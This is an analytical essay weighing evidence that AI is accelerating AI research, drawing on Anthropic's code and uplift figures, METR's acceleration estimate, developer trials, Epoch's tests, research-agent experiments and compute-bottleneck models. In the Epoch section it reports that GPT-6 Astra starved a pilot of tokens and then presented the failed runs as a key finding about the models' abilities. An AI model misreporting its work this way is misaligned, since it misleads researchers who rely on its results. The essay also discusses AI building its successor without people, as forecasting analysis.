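The best-known figures on AI's share of the work come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic gives the eightfold increase as its first example of AI speeding up AI development. Chan and colleagues also open by noting that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and then ask whether progress could radically accelerate. Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic report with Marina Favaro, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028.

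A fast takeoff depends on how quickly models improve, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Engineers have to turn the code into working systems, researchers have to get results from those systems, and the results have to make the next model more capable. Some of the gain can disappear at each step, so eight times as much code doesn't mean AI improves eight times as fast.

### What the figures measure

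The 80% figure is Claude's share of the lines of code that Anthropic accepted into production. The company's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. If anything, 80% is too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and other software generated some of the rest. But the figure only measures who wrote the code. If engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own, Claude could write all of it without saving them any time.

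The eightfold increase measures quantity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." The fourfold productivity gain that staff reported comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 members of Anthropic's research teams compared working with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, to working without AI.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

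Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time at the first kind and 20% at the second would win about 42% of the time overall. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone, since both models faced the same moments.

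In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader measure, the share of research and development that AI does itself. That share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, counting only work done with high-level human supervision. It is more relevant than a count of code, but it leaves out the help AI gives to people who supervise it closely. In March, when the share was 1%, staff already felt four times as productive. The share of work also doesn't measure the rate of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

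OpenAI's public figures mostly measure how much AI it uses. Chan and colleagues quote the company as reporting AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company". The share of its research compute that goes to coding models has grown 100-fold, but this measures input, and wasteful agents would raise it just as productive ones would. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

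### From code to engineering

More code is useful only if it works and someone needs it. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. Claude now reviews code too, but the company estimates that these reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Some of the extra code also does work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably not have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work on its priorities.

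METR's (2026) survey of technical workers shows how much the difference between speed and value matters. Respondents said AI raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, while the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value.

Eight times as much code could still mean a substantial gain. In METR's *Notes*, a page of rough research updates, Kwa argues that it implies an uplift (the factor by which AI raises someone's output) of more than 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone. To see why this is plausible, suppose that coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and that every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then let the researcher finish only 1.67 times as many projects, and so produce at most 1.67 times as much code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so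 its staff must be using much more code for each project.

The value of that extra code depends on how well it can replace other work. In a common economic model, people spend a fixed share of their time on coding, however fast it gets. If that share is 40%, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If it is a third, the factor is 2.

But the model assumes that the extra code is useful. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets people test more product ideas, yet they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

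### From engineering to research

Researchers also choose experiments, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. If a project takes 100 hours and 40 of them are coding, making the coding ten times faster reduces it to 4 hours. The project then takes 64 hours, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only raise this to 1.67, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved so little training time. Modest help with the rest of the job would therefore save more time than further gains in coding speed. If AI also halved the other 60 hours, the project would take 34 hours and research would be almost three times as fast.

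Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help with parts of research other than writing code. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

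Anthropic accepts that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when to give up on an approach. It argues that this may not hold AI back much, because most progress comes from small improvements and very little from rare breakthroughs. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI research depends on genius, but small improvements also require judgement, because a company has far more ideas than it can test.

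### From research to more capable models

A result from a small experiment may not improve a leading model. For example, the agents' method for supervising stronger models didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Progress also depends on chips for experiments and training, which AI coding tools don't supply.

In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain in researchers' productivity was about 1.6 times, rather than fourfold. Since research also needs computing power, Todd calculated that this gain would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress.

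Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning in reverse to ask how much more productive researchers must be if overall progress has doubled. If half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more training compute, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important to software progress, researchers must be 3², or nine, times as productive. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten now that faster progress has used up some of the easier ideas.

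By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting in informal Slack polls that their personal output had risen about twelvefold. That could be compatible with a twofold gain in the speed of AI progress. People who quote the staff's figure as a measure of AI progress exaggerate its speed, but a much lower figure for progress doesn't show that the staff were wrong about their own output.

### Why people misjudge their own uplift

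There are other reasons to doubt the staff's estimates. To answer the question, they have to imagine doing their current work without AI, which many of them haven't done for months. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic cites METR's research on this and expects the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

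In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

In that case, the survey supported the reassuring conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but relied on other evidence, such as its own tests. Staff surveys can therefore mislead in either direction. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

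### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about the last step, from research to capability, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for analysing data.

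The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on staff and training compute, and Anthropic's own forecasts. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by the public models alone, progress could look like a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

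In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Roughly doubling the pace of progress is a large acceleration, but it falls short of a fast takeoff.

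The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4. That result could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

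Most of the METR team settled on the twofold estimate, with its range of 1.3 to 3, based on the scores and other evidence. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a guess about October 2026. It is unrelated to the 80% of merged code that Claude wrote. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

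The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest. A new kind of model can also make an index rise faster. Reasoning models apparently did so in an earlier acceleration, which Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, found in data from 2023 onward.

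More computing power for experiments may also have sped up research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. The paper's model makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both doubled, the pace would double, but the extra labour alone would raise it only 1.46-fold. AI would then account for slightly less than half of the increase, even if it had caused all of the growth in labour. The distinction matters because a software loop has to work without extra chips.

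Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the opposite view, that labour has accelerated and compute has not. Anthropic could settle the disagreement by publishing how much its research compute has grown. If Davidson is right, the strictest theories of a compute bottleneck are wrong, because they predict that extra labour would make little difference. Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress later. The assessment convinced Davidson that full automation of AI research is much closer, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion would be afterwards.

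That distinction also applies to Cotra's calculation that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling doesn't show that it will compound. Cotra notes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because researchers also use up the easier ideas faster. METR found no bottleneck ahead. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers saw "signs of life."

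### What the redactions hide

The redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could describe only the general kinds of information they contain, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. It had sole control over its conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the reasoning behind them, including the 80% figure.

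Bot Mutiny mentions two other problems. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

These are good reasons to be less confident in the result, but they are not evidence that progress didn't accelerate, since the removed material could support a higher or a lower estimate.

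### The marketing objection

Some sceptics go further and treat the figures as advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio mentions this alongside the code figures and METR's estimate, and remarks that "boom" is the key word in the AI boom. Anthropic had a financial motive to look as if it was advancing quickly, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't show that the figures are false.

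Anthropic also had a reason to report a lower number, because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the speed of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, centered just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also concludes that the public report understated the acceleration, which would be unusual if the report were marketing.

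METR based its estimate on the performance of finished models, training data from inside the company and interviews, and treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. The objection that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity therefore applies to Anthropic's eightfold figure but not to METR's estimate.

Salvaggio's better objection is that benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. Companies train their models on such tasks, so scores can rise without the models improving as much at choosing hypotheses or recognising dead ends. METR acknowledges this limit, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the finding significant. The objection does not settle how much the skills that benchmarks do measure help AI research.

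### Measuring automated researchers directly

Anthropic could improve its test of research judgement by sampling moments at random and running both the AI's suggestion and the person's, instead of asking Claude which was better. It could then count how often each led to a useful result for the same amount of computing. This would show whether AI chooses experiments better than people do, not only whether it can correct their mistakes.

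Outside evaluators could test complete projects. METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research task and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. But METR had access for only ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. In a stronger test, AI agents and a human team would get the same unsolved problem and the same number of chips. Graders would judge the results without knowing which team had produced them, and the company would try the best ones on a much larger model.

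Companies also need to report on overall AI progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring figures on how much of the research AI produces, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. If AI's share of the research rose but algorithmic efficiency improved no faster, much of the gain from automation would not be reaching the models. If efficiency improved faster with no extra chips or staff, that would be direct evidence that automated researchers were speeding up AI progress.

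## The objection that AI does poorly in ordinary work

Anthropic's staff say AI has made them far more productive, but many people in other jobs have noticed no such change. When Patel published his forecast of superintelligence by 2030, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day. Jim, who has such a job, commented that "this is not what I am seeing at all."

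Patel largely accepts the observation. In his November 2026 reply, he says AI is still worse than people at almost everything. It does well at clearly defined coding tasks, but he counts these as a small fraction of IT, which he puts at 1% of the economy. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that are easy to check, so AI could become very good at it while remaining mediocre elsewhere. He expects such an AI to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

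Jim's experience hardly bears on whether AI can speed up AI research. It is more relevant to Patel's further claim that this research would soon produce models that are good at most jobs. Patel supports that claim by arguing that progress in AI has been general so far. GPT-6 has uneven abilities, but it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did.

### Developers who were slower with AI

People who share Jim's doubts often cite a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

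The trial covered software engineering, which is closer to AI research than most office work, so at the time it was reasonable evidence about the software loop. It is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. But it still shows that personal impressions can be unreliable. The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points, so Jim could also be wrong about its effect on his.

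METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

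The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to 2 hours each but doesn't help with the rest. The total falls from 200 hours to 146, a saving of 27%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

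METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

A newer experiment avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The comparison is closer to what the software loop depends on, because it measures how much a better model helps with AI research. However, the experiment was a pilot with only one task, which had a clear score.

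### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025.

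By July 2026, the best score was 16%. According to The Decoder, agents had up to 24 hours of computing per project and more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D graphics. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Some of the rise since 2025 came from better software around the models rather than from better models.

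Anyone who cited the 2.5% as a sign that AI was far from doing real jobs has had to update the figure quickly, though one reader was still quoting it as the best score in November 2026. But the index was never strong evidence about the software loop. An AI company doesn't need an animator to train a better model, so neither failure nor success at animation shows how strong the loop is.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is much closer to AI research. It graded them by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

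In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated researcher that often made this mistake would waste computing power and mislead anyone who built on its results.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

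An average of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. If an employee needs ten hours to do a task but seven to check and fix an AI's version, AI saves three hours. Once the AI's version is reliable enough to use unchecked, it saves all ten. Epoch has already reached that point with one kind of basic chart, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered also keeps the average score down, so the score can understate how much work AI has taken over.

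### Why the loop can run on narrow capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, and in it only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI could therefore be useless to Jim without weakening that feedback loop.

Progress in broad capabilities might not accelerate even if the AI research feedback loop does. Progress in algorithms accelerates if making them 1% more efficient raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If it raises the rate by 1.1%, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 7% each time efficiency doubles. But suppose each doubling also makes further efficiency gains 13% less useful for office work, for example because data about that work is scarce. AI's progress in office work would then slow by about 7% with every doubling, even as AI research kept accelerating.

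Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also cover much of mathematics and programming, and it could spill over into other work. For example, an AI trying to raise benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from very little data while in use, which would help with nearly every job.

A weakness Jim sees at work could also hold back AI research. If AI does badly in his job because it has no data on his industry, that hardly matters to an AI company. But if it does badly because it can't learn from weeks of corrections, an automated researcher would have the same trouble on a long project. Patel has himself argued for a year and a half that poor learning ability makes today's models less productive. Jim's objection would be stronger if he said what goes wrong in his job and why it would also go wrong in AI research.

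His experience is also relevant to how AI is funded. In a larger version of the model, revenue from useful AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. If AI kept disappointing customers, investors might stop paying for more chips. This would weaken forecasts that depend on a growing stock of chips more than it would weaken the case for an explosion on the chips companies already own.

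### The argument from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think a "normal" technology can still be important, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, organisations have good reason to move slowly even after a product works.

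Recent data on businesses fit this picture. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

AI's poor performance in ordinary work is good evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy, but it is little evidence about the pace of AI research. An AI company can give its staff a new model as soon as it works. It doesn't need to build a new factory, and most of the people who have to change their habits build AI for a living. The company may still need time to reorganise its work, but probably much less than a hospital or a bank would.

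Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that runaway self-improvement in AI is imminent, and they need different evidence for that. Narayanan's objection that delegating a task to AI isn't the same as automating it concerns research directly. In August 2026 he and Kapoor also published an experiment on AI research, which acknowledges that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon.

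### Agents on open-ended research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that Salvaggio cites. Human researchers graded AI agents' answers to the questions behind two of the researchers' own unpublished papers. They had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and judged the agents' work as reviewers there would.

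One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. For the other, the agent had to design a detector that flags when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPU credits.

The persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had no trouble with the engineering, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' opening ideas were also sensible and resembled those the human authors had started with.

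The agents tested their ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and when early experiments failed, they gave up on the ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

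AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the check that open-ended research lacks, and that companies could use it to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

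The researchers repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's coding tool, in case the software around Opus 4.8 had caused the failures. The new agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a suitable real-world dataset but made no novel contribution either.

This is a much better argument against a fast takeoff than Jim's, because the study tested automated researchers on research. But it covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. No human team worked under the same limits, and the original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

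A larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much comes from such research and how much from improving well-defined measures, which Patel expects to matter most. If small improvements are enough, as Anthropic argues, agents don't need to write good conference papers. But if small improvements soon run out without new ideas, the agents' failure to recover from dead ends would be a serious obstacle.

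Researchers could learn more by giving the same questions to successive models and to human teams with equal budgets, and by using more questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) contains 15 open scientific problems, each with an earlier paper and its code and data. Graders check each submission against success conditions set by a scientist in the field, and separately check for misconduct that would make the results untrustworthy.

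### From faster research to a transformed economy

Supporters of fast takeoff make the opposite mistake when they treat faster AI research as proof that the economy is about to change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often make together: AI will soon greatly speed up its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast is evidence for faster AI research, but it doesn't show how quickly a hospital, a builder or a government department could put better models to use.

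METR's finding also relies mainly on a benchmark index, and models with the same index score can differ greatly in practical work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks. A faster rise on the index could therefore improve ordinary work less than one would expect from the scores.

Patel predicts a year with as much AI progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Much of the progress between those two models took place during the three years in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity. Repeating that progress within a year would be a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't necessarily transform the economy that year.

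The next such leap could still have a much larger effect than the last one. Many tasks may be like Epoch's charts, where AI saves little until its work is good enough to use unchecked. If one year of research took AI past that point in thousands of occupations, employers would have a much stronger reason to adopt it than they do now. To predict a rapid transformation, Patel would need evidence that AI is close to that point in most jobs and that employers would reorganise quickly once it got there.

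A fast takeoff could still be dangerous even if the economy changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power between companies or countries, and that people would have less time to put safeguards in place. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the change will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect.

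## The objection that research needs chips for experiments

An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or builders to adopt AI, but it still needs chips for experiments. Machine learning is an experimental field, so finding out whether a new training recipe beats the old one means training a model with it, which takes computing power. A million AI researchers could therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software explosion, though he ends up unconvinced.

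AI researchers might have to queue for chips to run their experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers. Even if the whole sum went to experiments, each researcher would get only $2,500 a year. METR gave each model up to $10,000 for its work on the NanoGPT speedrun alone.

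### Two other claims about chips

People often confuse this objection with the claim that new chips are slow to make. That claim matters only if research needs more chips than companies can already get. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. In principle, OpenAI could get seven to ten times as much computing power by renting or buying chips that already exist. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore ease for a while even if chip production didn't speed up.

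Another claim is that the final training run of each new model needs more chips. Final runs take up a small part of what companies spend on research computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Halving the cost of OpenAI's final runs would have freed only 5% of its R&D computing for experiments.

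### Substitutes and complements

Whether the queue stops progress depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. One researcher might spend a week planning a single decisive test, while another runs fifty tests and sees what works. Labour and computing power are substitutes if the first approach does about as well as the second, and complements if the planning is worth little without the fifty tests.

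Economists usually describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If L is the amount of research labour, K is the amount of computing power for experiments, and both have equal weight, research output Y is

Y = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of KL.

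If compute is fixed at 1 and labour starts at 1, output also starts at 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 2/(1 + 1/L). Multiplying labour by 100 raises output to 2/1.01, or 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. When σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output is ((1 + √L)/2)². Multiplying labour by 100 raises output to 5.5², or about 30, and output has no upper limit as labour grows. The table gives research output for these and two other values of σ.

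| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress slows once output nears the cap. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that software could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

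But a fast takeoff is still possible if the ceiling is high. With a ceiling of 32, AI could for a time make a year's progress in less than two weeks, whereas with a ceiling of 2 it would need at least six months. Sceptics of a fast takeoff therefore have to show that σ is well below 1.

### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Economists have often estimated σ for labour and machinery in ordinary industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would limit research to about six times its present pace. AI research may well differ from manufacturing in this respect, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

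The method relies on prices. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. If σ is 2, a company that minimizes its costs will use four times as much computing per researcher, and computing will take up a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, the company will use only about 1.4 times as much, and computing's share will shrink.

Over these years the price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more computing that its share of their spending grew. The simpler version of the model therefore gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can replace compute very well, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

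The other version counts experiments instead of calculations. It assumes that a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the computing in the company's main training runs. Calculations got cheaper, but training runs grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive. For example, if a calculation costs a tenth of what it did and training runs are 100 times as large, an experiment that uses 1% of a training run costs ten times as much. In this version, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something whose price was rising, as people do with things they can't replace. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

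Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The simpler one is based on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result.

Neither estimate is very reliable. There are fewer than 30 observations, the staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, so the second estimate can't reflect what companies did when they could run more or fewer experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and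 Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

The first estimate also omits algorithmic progress, which makes an experiment of a given quality cheaper, just as better chips do. If algorithmic efficiency improved twice as fast as calculations got cheaper relative to wages, the same spending would imply a σ of about 1.5. Faster improvement would bring σ closer to 1 but never below it, so this correction weakens the case for substitutes without reversing it.

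### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought argues that estimates from factories make chips look more important to AI research than they are. Those estimates usually come from data in which labour per machine varied only about twofold, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also cover short periods. Over decades, companies redesign their work to use whatever has become plentiful, and σ seems to be closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could do this redesign in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding out which new ways of working succeed could itself require experiments.

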